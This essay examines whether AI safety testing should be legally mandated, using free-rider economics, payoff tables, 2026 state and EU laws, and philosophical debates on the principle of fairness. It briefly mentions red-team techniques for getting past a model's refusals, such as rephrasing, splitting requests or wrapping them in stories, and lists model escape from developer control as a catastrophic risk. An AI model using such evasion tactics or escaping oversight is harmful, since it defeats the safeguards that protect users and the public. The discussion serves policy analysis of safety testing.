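# Should safety testing bind every AI developer? Free riding, opt-out and shared risk reduction

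## What a testing mandate covers and what opting out means

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm, though some test far more thoroughly than others. A testing mandate legally requires every developer above a certain threshold to have its models tested in this way.

Suppose five companies build the most capable models. Before each release, four of them spend months and a good deal of money testing whether the new model could help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous pathogen. If it could, they retrain the model, add filters or hold back the release. They also report the security holes that their models find in widely used software, and the software's makers fix them. The fifth company does none of this and releases its model as soon as it is good enough to sell. It pays nothing toward the others' work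 but still benefits from it, because there are fewer AI-assisted attacks and fewer frightened voters, and some of the holes its model could have exploited are fixed before the model comes out. But its own model is still as dangerous as before and may cause the disaster that the other four worked to prevent.

The fifth company benefits from work it did not pay for, and it separately puts other people at risk. Much of the disagreement over whether the law should make such a company test is about whether the benefit or the risk matters, and how large each one is.

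### The economic terms

A public good is something that nobody can stop others from using, and that one party can use without leaving less for the rest. Street lighting is the usual example. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a lower chance that some model helps an attacker bring down the power grid. The fifth company benefits from that lower risk along with everyone else on the grid, without reducing their benefit.

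A benefit is non-excludable when those who produce it cannot withhold it from those who did not help. All public goods are non-excludable, but some non-excludable benefits can be used up, such as public tolerance of AI. If four companies' models behave well, the whole industry gets some of the credit, and the four cannot stop a fifth company from benefiting. A bad accident at the fifth company then leaves less goodwill for the other four. Public tolerance may already be low, since the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought that AI had been developing "too fast".

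Free riding means benefiting from something others pay for without paying one's own share. The fifth company appears to do exactly this, but the definition assumes that it owes a share, and we cannot determine that from economics alone. Few people would call someone a free rider for enjoying the sight of a neighbour's front garden without paying towards it.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a criminal uses the fifth company's model to lock up a hospital's records, the patients bear part of the cost of a release decision they had no part in. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois seems to have had such costs in mind when he signed an AI safety law in July 2026. The Daily Herald reported him as saying that the alternative was to let a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". Externalities can also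 be beneficial, as when four companies make the world safer for the fifth.

A club good is a shared good that members can keep to themselves. A pool of incident reports, in which companies describe what went wrong with their models, is a club good if only contributors can read it. The owners often decide whether a good is a club good. The inventors of a test method, for example, can publish it for all five companies to use or share it only with each other. Governments face the same choice. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the small division of the US Commerce Department that assesses new models, has stopped publishing its research. Its findings presumably reach fewer developers than before.

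A company that does not test may still benefit from the testing other companies do. It may gain from fewer disasters, less public backlash, test methods it can copy, and repairs that others make to software flaws before its own model appears. Evidence is needed to determine how much each of these is worth to the company.

### What "testing" covers

People use the word for at least three different activities, and a law can require one of them without the others.

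Testers measure a model's capabilities by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, and seeing how far it gets. The law partly determines which capabilities count as dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Pritzker signed, concerns single incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It also lists the ways a model could contribute: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, carried out without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of the developer or user.

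Safeguard testing checks whether the protections around a model hold. A model may be able to explain how to culture a pathogen but refuse to do so. Testers try to get past the refusals and filters as an attacker would, by rephrasing the request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or wrapping it in a story. One reason to test safeguards and capabilities separately is that strong safeguards can make up for alarming capabilities. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be fit for release when a somewhat weaker model with none is not. The Illinois Act calls for large developers to set out both how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to assess the effectiveness of their mitigations.

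Auditing examines the company and its procedures. From January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer under the Illinois Act must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Much of this depends on whether the company has followed the safety framework that the Act requires it to write and publish. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company that sets weak standards and meets them could therefore well pass.

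So Illinois has only a limited testing mandate. A large developer must write down how it tests, do what it has written, and let an outsider check that it did. The company chooses the tests and decides what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

None of these activities makes a model safer by itself. The four companies in the example lowered the risk because they acted on what they found. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, has made this point about outside testers, who "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). If the benefits of testing come from the repairs that follow, a law that requires tests but leaves repairs optional may produce little benefit.

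A mandate also has to specify who does the testing. The developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, is among those who insist that companies should not "grade their own homework". Outside firms are the obvious alternative, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In July 2025, California's lawmakers amended their frontier AI bill to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement from the final text. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar requirement after what CSIS calls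 fierce opposition.

### Three ways to stay outside

In this debate, opting out means legally staying outside a testing regime. A company that skips tests the law requires is breaking the law rather than opting out.

A developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme. For example, members of the Paris call for AI safety and security agree to some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on it in November 2026.

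A developer can use an exemption or an alternative that the rules provide. For example, Illinois does not require a safety framework or an annual audit from a start-up that trains a very large model but had less than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A developer can also operate beyond the law's reach, for example by building its model in a country with no testing law and offering it only to users there.

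A company can stay out of one scheme and still test its models. The chief executives of Google and Meta signed a different voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, and Google DeepMind has an agreement that lets the federal government evaluate its models before release. An exempt company may also still have some duties. The Illinois start-up must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Most real cases are less clear-cut than the fifth company in the example, which does nothing at all.

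How many developers can use an exemption depends on where the law sets its thresholds. The Illinois Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models from 10²⁵ upwards, a tenth of that. CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two, based on May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Such counts are rough because companies seldom publish the figure, and they quickly go out of date. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed computing threshold therefore catches more models each year, but it may still miss dangerous ones. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he objected that smaller,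 specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so. The EU partly addresses this by allowing its AI Office to designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

As written, the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to leave developers little room to opt out by locating elsewhere. They apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which Crowell & Moring take to mean, in effect, every major frontier developer in the world. But the Illinois attorney general, for example, would have a hard time enforcing the law against a company with no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

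### The law in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test their models. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides only for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access. In August the White House said the framework was final but did not publish it, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The September accord is also voluntary, though its signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Binding duties come from the states and from Europe. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring large developers to publish how they assess and reduce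 catastrophic risks, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, either themselves or through outside evaluators, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the details. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require a National Security Agency review before release, and Senate negotiators want the government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January, but in early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and Trump has objected to anything that might hold the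 industry back.

### Four positions

People take four positions on whether the law should bind every developer. Two favour a mandate, and a person can consistently hold both. The first is that a developer that opts out is free riding on the others' work, and that the law may make it do its share of that work. The second is that developers have a duty to test because an untested model poses a risk to people outside the industry, regardless of what its maker gains from its rivals. Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that no mandate is necessary if members get rewards that outsiders cannot, such as access to pooled incident reports. Opponents of any mandate hold that the expense, delay and lost innovation would outweigh the extra safety.

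## The argument that opting out is free riding

Economists worked out this argument for public goods in general decades before anyone applied it to AI. In 1954 Paul Samuelson argued that a market cannot settle how much of a public good to produce, because people have a reason to hide how much they want it. Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes his remark that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Bakers can learn from their sales how much bread to bake, because people who want bread have to pay for it. But someone who wants street lighting can pretend not to care, let the neighbours pay for it, and still benefit from it.

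Mancur Olson, another American economist, applied similar reasoning to any group whose members want the same thing. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that such a group won't necessarily act to get it, although many social scientists had assumed it would. His example is an industry of many small firms that sell the same product. They all want a high price, and they could keep it high by producing less. But if one firm cuts its output alone, it sells less and the price falls anyway, because the others don't cut theirs. So each firm produces more, and they all end up poorer.

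Olson concluded that the members of a large group will not contribute to a common goal unless someone forces them to or offers a separate reward to those who help. He thought this held even when they all agreed on the goal and how to reach it. His main evidence was taxation. Citizens get defence and law courts from the state, and many of them love their country, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

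Olson's argument applies to any non-excludable good, including those Samuelson left out because people can use them up. It therefore covers public tolerance of AI.

### Five developers and a test that costs 30

Suppose five developers are each about to release a model. Testing a model and fixing the problems found costs its developer $30 million. Each tested model is worth $10 million to every developer, including the one that paid for the test, because it makes a disaster or a public backlash less likely. It is worth another $60 million to the public.

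| Developers that test | Gain of each that tests | Gain of each that does not | Gain of all five together | Gain of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −20 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | −10 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 | 300 |

A developer that cares only about its own gain should stay out, because this leaves it 20 better off however many of the others test. It saves 30 and gives up only the 10 that its own test would have brought it. If none of the others tests, it breaks even by staying out and loses 20 by testing. If all four of the others test, it gains 40 by staying out and 20 by testing. All five developers can work this out, so nobody tests and everybody gets nothing. Yet they would all prefer the bottom row of the table, where everyone tests and each gains 20.

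Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates it with air pollution. One driver's exhaust makes almost no difference to the air that driver breathes, so each driver has little reason to cut it, and governments pass laws that force people to pollute less. People who want a testing mandate for AI can make the same case. The developers in the example are not malicious or mistaken about the risks, and better information would not help because they already know everything in the table.

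### What a mandate changes

Suppose a law fines any developer that skips the test. The expected fine must exceed the 20 a developer gains by skipping it, so if the regulator catches half of the offenders, a fine of just over 40 is enough. Testing then becomes the better choice for each developer, whatever the others do. If they all test, nobody pays the fine, each developer's gain rises from 0 to 20, and the public's rises from 0 to 300.

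A developer can therefore refuse to test today and still sincerely support a law requiring tests, just as most people who vote for a tax would not give the money voluntarily. In this example, a company that tested alone would lose 20, but it would gain 20 if the law made the other four test too.

On the same figures, developers would probably also press for exemptions, because each gains 20 under a law that binds all five but would gain 40 under a law that bound only the other four. The law can still be worth having if it does not reach everyone. If one developer is out of reach, the four bound developers still gain 10 each compared with having no law. If two are out of reach, the remaining three only break even. If three are out of reach, the remaining two each lose 10 and would have good reason to call the law unfair, even though the public gains 120 from it.

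### An agreement that takes effect only if four join

The developers might not need a law. They could draw up an agreement to test that takes effect only if at least four of them join. Many treaties have such a minimum-participation clause and come into force only once a set number of states have ratified them.

Suppose three developers have joined. If a fourth joins, the agreement takes effect, all four test, and each gains 10. If the fourth refuses, nobody tests and the fourth gains nothing, so it joins. The other three have the same reason to stay, since the agreement fails if any of them leaves. The clause removes the incentive to free ride by making each of the four necessary. It does not remove that incentive for the fifth developer, which gains 20 by joining and 40 by staying out.

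Without compulsion, the public still gets 240 of the 300 that it would get from a mandate. This seriously weakens the claim that only the law can get developers to test. The free rider ends up with four times as much as each member, but the others still cooperate.

Under such an agreement, every developer would rather be the fifth than one of the four, so each may wait for the others to commit, possibly for a long time, while untested models come out. The developers could avoid this by requiring all five to join. Each would then be necessary and would gain 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about groups of two: if the pair can agree to act together or not at all, neither can free ride on a self-interested partner. But requiring unanimity also lets any developer block the agreement, including one that is in a hostile country or thinks the risks are imaginary.

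Members also need to see whether the others keep their word. Once the agreement is in force, a member that secretly skips its test gains 30 from that release instead of 10. Suppose the others find out straight away and the agreement collapses. The cheater gains 30 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest member of a lasting agreement would have gained 40 after four releases. Cheating leaves a developer better off only if it expects few further releases or a long delay before anyone notices. Outside testers and auditors would help members detect cheating even if the agreement were entirely voluntary.

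The four members could also pay the fifth to test. Its test would be worth 10 to each of them, or 40 in all, but would leave the fifth 20 worse off. If each member paid it 6, all five would do better than before. But this would reward the developer that held out longest, so more of them would hold out next time.

### When developers value testing differently

Olson's strongest conclusions are about groups so large that nobody notices when one member stops contributing. He warned that none of these conclusions fully applies to small groups, where he expected some voluntary effort but usually less than would be best for the group as a whole. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they watch each other closely, so Olson's theory predicts too little testing rather than none. Consistent with this, several large developers already test their models, though no federal law requires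 it.

The exception arises partly because a single member may care enough to pay the whole cost. Suppose the largest of the five developers values its own test at 35 instead of 10, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose if its model causes a scandal. Testing costs it 30, so it gains 5 by testing even if nobody else does, and it would test without a rule. The other four each gain 10 from its test and pay nothing. Olson described this pattern as a surprising tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

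Although the largest developer is willing to test, each of the other four would be 20 worse off for testing, so the group gets one test instead of five. If the largest developer values each of the other tests at 10, a mandate would raise its gain from 5 to 45 at no extra cost to itself. A company in that position would have a selfish reason to ask for binding rules.

A developer can also value testing less than the others do. Suppose one of the five thinks the risks are exaggerated and values each tested model at only 5. If all five test, it spends 30 and gets a benefit of 25, so by its own estimate it would be better off if nobody tested. The Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* makes this objection bluntly, with the example that robbers will hardly want defence against crime, which economists often describe as something that everyone wants. The sceptical developer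 is not a robber, but it has not agreed that the benefit is worth what it would spend. Calling it a free rider seems wrong, although the public might still have good reason to make it test.

The false signals Samuelson described make it hard to distinguish a free rider from a developer that sincerely thinks the risks are exaggerated. A developer that values testing highly but hopes to avoid paying for it will make the same claim, so a regulator can't tell them apart just by asking. Internal documents might help, as might the amount a company spends to protect itself against the same risks, but a regulator would rarely have either before writing the rules.

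### Racing to release first

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). What they call responsible development includes testing a system, studying its likely effects on society and being willing to delay or abandon it.

They also argue that companies compete on speed. Testing takes months as well as money, and a company that releases first may win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, or hire scarce researchers. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind unless they cut theirs too. Once they all have, their order is roughly the same as before, but each has a more dangerous product. A rule that delays every company equally may therefore harm each one less than the same delay would if it acted alone, because no rival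 can use the time to overtake it.

Askell and colleagues set out when a company should cooperate, using two companies that each either develop responsibly or do not. Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to the other's cooperating. It gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

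A developer is therefore more likely to cooperate the more it trusts the other to cooperate, the more it gains if both cooperate, the less it loses by cooperating alone, the less it gains by defecting alone, and the worse the result if both defect.

The formula applies to the five developers if we treat the other four as a single block that either tests or does not. Then *a* = 20, *b* = −20, *c* = 40 and *d* = 0. The left side is 40*p* − 20 and the right side is 40*p*, so the left side is 20 less than the right side whatever the value of *p*. Trust therefore makes no difference, and even a developer that is certain the others will test does better by staying out.

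Trust starts to matter once something makes defection less attractive. Suppose business customers avoid the only untested model on the market, reducing *c* for its developer by 25, from 40 to 15. A developer should now test if it is more than 80% confident that the others will, since 40*p* − 20 exceeds 15*p* when *p* is above 0.8. Fines or liability for damage could also lower *c*. Askell and colleagues think that such pressures explain why drug companies, which also profit from being early, have not abandoned safety in a race to market. Lawsuits, regulators and customers make them bear more of the cost of a dangerous product.

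They acknowledge limits to the argument. It needs at least a moderate advantage to being first, and late entrants often do better, partly by free riding on the leader's research. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly and can reward cooperation and punish defection, so a one-round game like the one in the table probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. The model allows only full testing or none, whereas real companies can choose how much to test. A company may also unintentionally invest too little in safety because it has misjudged the danger.

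Someone who wants a testing mandate has to show that the public also loses when developers fail to cooperate. The fact that companies would all like to escape a situation doesn't by itself justify government intervention. In a price war, for example, every seller would prefer higher prices, but customers benefit from the competition, and antitrust law exists partly to preserve it. In the table the public loses 300, but those figures are invented.

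Askell and colleagues do not call for a mandate either. They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks, sharing research, opening development to oversight, and giving companies more reason to meet safety standards. They worry that regulators would understand the technology poorly and that companies could move abroad to avoid a national law. Their paper supports the claim that developers have a reason to test too little, but leaves open whether a mandate is the best remedy.

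### One careless developer and the industry's standing

In the example, each test is worth 10 to every developer. That value could come from protecting a shared reputation. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI companies have such a reputation, and that one company's carelessness could ruin it for all of them. Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI, so his employer could gain if lawmakers followed his advice. He states that the company did not fund the research.

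Suppose a disaster caused by any one model would cost each of the five developers 100 in lost sales and new restrictions, and skipping the tests on one model makes such a disaster 10 percentage points more likely. This adds 50 to the industry's expected loss, but the developer that skips the tests bears only 10 of it. That developer saves 30, and its rivals bear the other 40. Trout calls this "a classic free-rider problem" and expects companies to take much less care than would be efficient. In his worst case, the industry collapses and the public loses the benefits of AI for a generation.

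Trout applies the free-riding argument to rare and very severe accidents, after which the public may not distinguish between one AI company and another. Customers can judge a chatbot's everyday reliability fairly well, because reviews and benchmarks show how often it makes things up or writes broken code. A company with a poor product of that kind mostly hurts itself. Business customers find it harder to judge what they are buying, but insurers have begun to cover smaller accidents, and Trout sees less need for the government to intervene there.

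Trout admits that no such accident has happened in AI, so there is no direct evidence of how the public would react. He relies on other industries, mainly nuclear power, which lost support well beyond the countries where its worst accidents took place. The comparison is reasonable but far from exact, because most people never choose a reactor, whereas many use an AI model every day and might switch to a competitor's.

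A smaller incident in June 2026 fits his account less well. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, describes how the US government in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company found a way around its safeguards. The government did not impose the same penalty on OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Sexton considers similarly capable. However, nobody had died, and Sexton suspects that politics played a part, so the episode is weak evidence of how voters would respond to a catastrophe.

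Trout also describes a danger that remains even if no company is selfish. If five well-meaning developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23%. That chance grows with every developer that enters the field. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason for common rules, or at least for sharing information before a release. But it has nothing to do with free riding, since the developer that releases the dangerous model may have spent more on safety than anyone else.

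Trout thinks the companies will struggle to solve these problems by themselves. They would have to trust their competitors, make credible promises, and agree on how carefully to work without breaking antitrust law. He thinks the government should require them to join a common scheme. That conclusion depends a good deal on how much the companies share a reputation, which nobody has measured.

### Who argues for binding rules, and on what grounds

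The best-known calls for binding rules in the United States in 2026 came from OpenAI, a think tank and a congressman. One might expect OpenAI, at least, to complain about free riders, since it already tests its models and would presumably like its rivals to bear the same cost.

OpenAI had not always been so keen on regulation. Axios (2025) interviewed its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, in March 2025 and reported that the leading AI companies had moved away from asking for rules and towards policies that would help them grow and beat China. But by September 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing rules and independent assessment. OpenAI has since backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits, but not the whole bill, according to CBS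 News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Lehane's main reason is that AI is advancing quickly and may soon speed up its own development, which he says "demands more than voluntary commitments". He adds that laboratories should not be left to set their own rules, and that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. His point about trust is closest to Trout's argument, since all developers would benefit from greater public trust. But Lehane does not say that some developers benefit from this trust without helping to earn it.

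He also wants the rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and not to start-ups. That makes sense if the reason for regulating a company is the danger of its models. It fits less well with a complaint about free riding, because start-ups also benefit when larger companies prevent a disaster. The company may have more self-interested reasons for its position, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

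Sexton, writing for Third Way, compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which the government regulates before they reach the public. He objects to voluntary testing because developers can "walk away at any time", leaving their models unchecked. A developer that did so might well become a free rider, but that is not his objection. He also wants to replace improvised decisions, such as the one about Fable 5, with a predictable procedure.

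In November, Representative Gottheimer called for government reviews of powerful models before release and said voluntary testing could not replace such oversight, according to MeriTalk. His concern is national security, specifically cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. MeriTalk does not report him saying anything about one developer benefiting from another's tests.

So none of the three uses the free-rider argument. Trout makes it explicitly, and Askell and colleagues describe the same incentives without calling for a mandate. Some campaigners share Olson's expectation that companies won't do enough on their own. Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that "they probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". But a person can expect this simply because testing is expensive, without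 thinking that anyone is free riding.

The politicians and campaigners may have been sensible to base their argument on the benefit to the public. In the table, universal testing is worth 100 to the five developers together and 300 to the public. A voter has little reason to care how the developers divide the 100, but may care a great deal about losing a share of the 300.

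## Whether benefiting from others' testing creates a duty to join

A testing mandate could leave every developer better off and still be unfair to one that never agreed to it. A company that stays out can admit that it benefits from its rivals' tests but deny that it owes them anything, since it never asked them to test. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether this argument works, mostly in the case of citizens who never agreed to obey the law but benefit because other people do.

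### The principle of fairness

Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, gives the example of a farming village threatened by bandits. Some farmers organise a defence, taking turns as sentries at the valley's borders. A farmer who refuses his turn is still safer because the others keep watch. According to the principle of fairness, he owes them a turn because he benefits from theirs.

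The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in 1955, and John Rawls gave a fuller one in 1964. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, quotes both. Hart's version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A number of people run a joint enterprise according to rules, and they restrict their own liberty by following those rules.
2. Another person has benefited because they did so.
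3. Therefore, those who followed the rules when required have a right that this person follow them too.

Hart thought that the person owes this duty to the other members and not to the state, although the rules may give officials the authority to enforce it. Rawls's version is more demanding:

1. A scheme of cooperation is just and benefits everyone in it.
2. It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
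3. Cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least some loss of liberty.
4. A person who does not cooperate can still share in the benefits if nearly all the others do.
5. This person has accepted the benefits.
6. Therefore, this person has a duty to do their part.

Simmons doubts that Rawls needs the second premise. He imagines a town that bans watering lawns in the evening to maintain water pressure, though the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the ban. A resident who breaks the ban does no harm, but he still takes advantage of the neighbours who obey it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself from testing by showing that four tested models are enough to protect the industry's reputation.

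Both versions assume that a scheme already exists. Suppose four companies test their models only because each fears lawsuits. They have no joint enterprise, and a fifth company that benefits from their testing is like a shopkeeper whose neighbours' burglar alarms happen to keep thieves off the street. Companies that have agreed on common standards have a better claim against the fifth. If no company tests, none is free riding, so the principle gives no reason to introduce a mandate in the case where a mandate would achieve the most. Once a mandate is in force, though, companies that comply could use the principle against one that evades the mandate.

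### Nozick's objection

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines a neighbourhood whose residents find a public address system and decide to use it for entertainment. They assign each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident sometimes opens his window and enjoys listening. After 138 days, his turn comes. Nozick thinks he has no duty to take it, because he may have known all along that a year of broadcasts was not worth a day of his time.

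We could add a condition that the benefit to a person must outweigh the burden of doing their share. Nozick thinks the principle needs at least this condition, but he would still reject the principle with it added. For the resident, the broadcasts might only just outweigh the burden, while his neighbours value them highly, yet he would have to do as much as they do. Or he might want a different programme and refuse his turn to draw attention to that alternative, since taking part would make the existing programme harder to change.

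Nozick compares the neighbours to someone who throws books into other people's houses and then demands payment. The thrower has even less of a claim if he does it for the exercise. This fits AI companies rather well, because they test partly for their own reasons, such as keeping business customers, and making their rivals safer may be a side effect.

Nozick also denies that people may enforce every duty owed to them. Even if the resident did owe his neighbours a day, they would need a further argument to justify forcing him to give it. Anyone who defends a mandate on grounds of fairness must therefore show both that the developer owes its share and that the state may compel it to contribute.

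Much of the objection's appeal comes from the value of running one's own life. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, takes Nozick's main concern to be that other people should not be able to enrol a person in their projects just by making those projects useful to him. This concern is weaker for a company. Governments routinely impose duties on companies without their consent, such as keeping accounts, and few people think this violates anyone's freedom as conscripting a neighbour would. The owners and staff do have lives to run, but a rule about testing a product restricts them much less than it restricts the company.

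### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Rawls required a person to have accepted the benefits, and Simmons thinks this requirement is very important. He imagines that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. He has benefited, but nobody would say he accepted the benefit. To accept it, he must have wanted it when he received it, made some effort to get it, or at least not tried to avoid it.

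A developer chooses to take some of the benefits of its rivals' work. For example, it may download a test that a rival has published or copy the design of a filter. But the rival could have shared these only with companies that test, so they do little to justify a mandate. A lower risk of disaster is different, because the developer benefits from it no matter what it does.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, explains that, for Simmons, a person accepts benefits of this kind only if he has certain attitudes and beliefs, including the knowledge that they come from a cooperative scheme. AI companies would usually meet the knowledge condition, since they follow their rivals closely. It is harder to establish whether they want the benefit. A developer that cites the industry's good safety record when it lobbies against new rules is plainly using that record.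 Another might say that the tests are a waste of money and that it would be happy to see them stop. If it means this, it has a good case, on Simmons's view, that it owes nothing.

A law could hardly rely on that distinction, because it would reward the false signals that Samuelson described.

### Benefits that nobody can refuse

Arneson had proposed a way round this problem in 1982. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, quotes his version of the principle, in which those who pay their share have a right that the other beneficiaries pay too, provided that:

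- the benefit is non-excludable and worth its cost to each recipient;
- the scheme divides the burdens fairly;
- it is not feasible to get people to join by offering them separate private benefits;
- people either accept the benefit voluntarily or could not possibly do so.

Simmons's objection fails under the last condition, because nobody can choose whether to live in a world with fewer AI-assisted attacks, and so not having chosen it does not excuse a developer. But the developer can still appeal to the condition about private benefits. If its rivals could persuade it to join by offering access to a pool of incident reports, they have no right to force it to join. On Arneson's version, then, the fairness argument supports a mandate only if voluntary schemes with rewards for members would fail.

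Klosko thinks that Nozick's examples persuade people because the benefits in them are so small. He distinguishes goods that are merely nice to have, such as neighbourhood broadcasts, from goods that every member of a community needs for an acceptable life, such as physical security. He calls the latter presumptive goods, because we can presume that everyone wants them. In one of his examples, car exhaust has made a territory's air so bad that people with lung conditions struggle to breathe, and the residents agree to restrict driving and modify their cars. Klosko argues that a driver who would prefer not to comply has a duty to do so, even though he never joined the scheme and merely goes about his business.

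On this view, whether a developer has a duty to join depends heavily on what the testing is for. Protection from an engineered pandemic or a long power cut is a presumptive good. Public goodwill toward AI companies isn't one, however much the companies value it, because many people live acceptable lives without caring whether the industry thrives. A developer might therefore have a duty to help prevent catastrophes but no duty to help protect the industry's reputation. However, Klosko allows a scheme that already supplies a presumptive good to add lesser ones, as long as the whole package remains fair and its benefits still outweigh its burdens.

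Klosko also requires the benefits to clearly outweigh the burdens for the community as a whole, and so for its typical member. The defenders of the Alamo, surrounded by a much larger Mexican army, had almost no chance of winning, so they could not oblige a dissenter to stay and fight. Klosko writes, "Hopeless causes require volunteers." A developer could make a similar argument if it had good evidence that the required tests miss most of the dangers, or that developers beyond the law's reach will cause the same disasters anyway.

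Koltonski objects that Klosko has not explained why receiving an important good creates a duty. He thinks the importance of a good mainly helps outsiders judge whether somebody really benefits from it. He argues instead that people owe a share of the burden if they rely on what a scheme provides in pursuing their own plans, even if they would be better off without the scheme. A developer relies on its rivals in this sense if it releases a model assuming that software makers have already fixed the flaws those rivals found.

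### What makes free riding unfair

Cullity starts with a case that most people find easy to judge. A town's buses and trams run on an honour system, and one passenger rides without buying a ticket. Her ride costs the others nothing, so harm can't be what makes it unfair. Cullity argues that it is unfair because the passenger gives herself "objectionably preferential treatment". The service exists only because other people are willing to pay for it, and she is not.

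Cullity then describes a lake where pollution from fishing boats has begun to reduce the catch. Every fisherman agrees to stop polluting and help pay for a clean-up, except one, who says he never asked for cleaner water and will carry on as before. Cullity thinks this fisherman is being unfair in the same way as the passenger. Most people who defend Nozick would disagree, because the passenger takes her ride, whereas the fisherman merely receives cleaner water.

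Cullity asks what difference it makes that a fare-dodger takes the ride. Passengers who pay also intend to take it, so that intention cannot be unfair in itself. An intention to ride without paying does seem unfair, but some fare-dodgers never form it. One might board expecting to buy a ticket from a conductor, find no conductor, and decide to keep quiet. Like the fisherman, she receives a benefit first and then refuses to pay for it. Cullity concludes that anyone who thinks the fare-dodger unfair should think the same of the fisherman.

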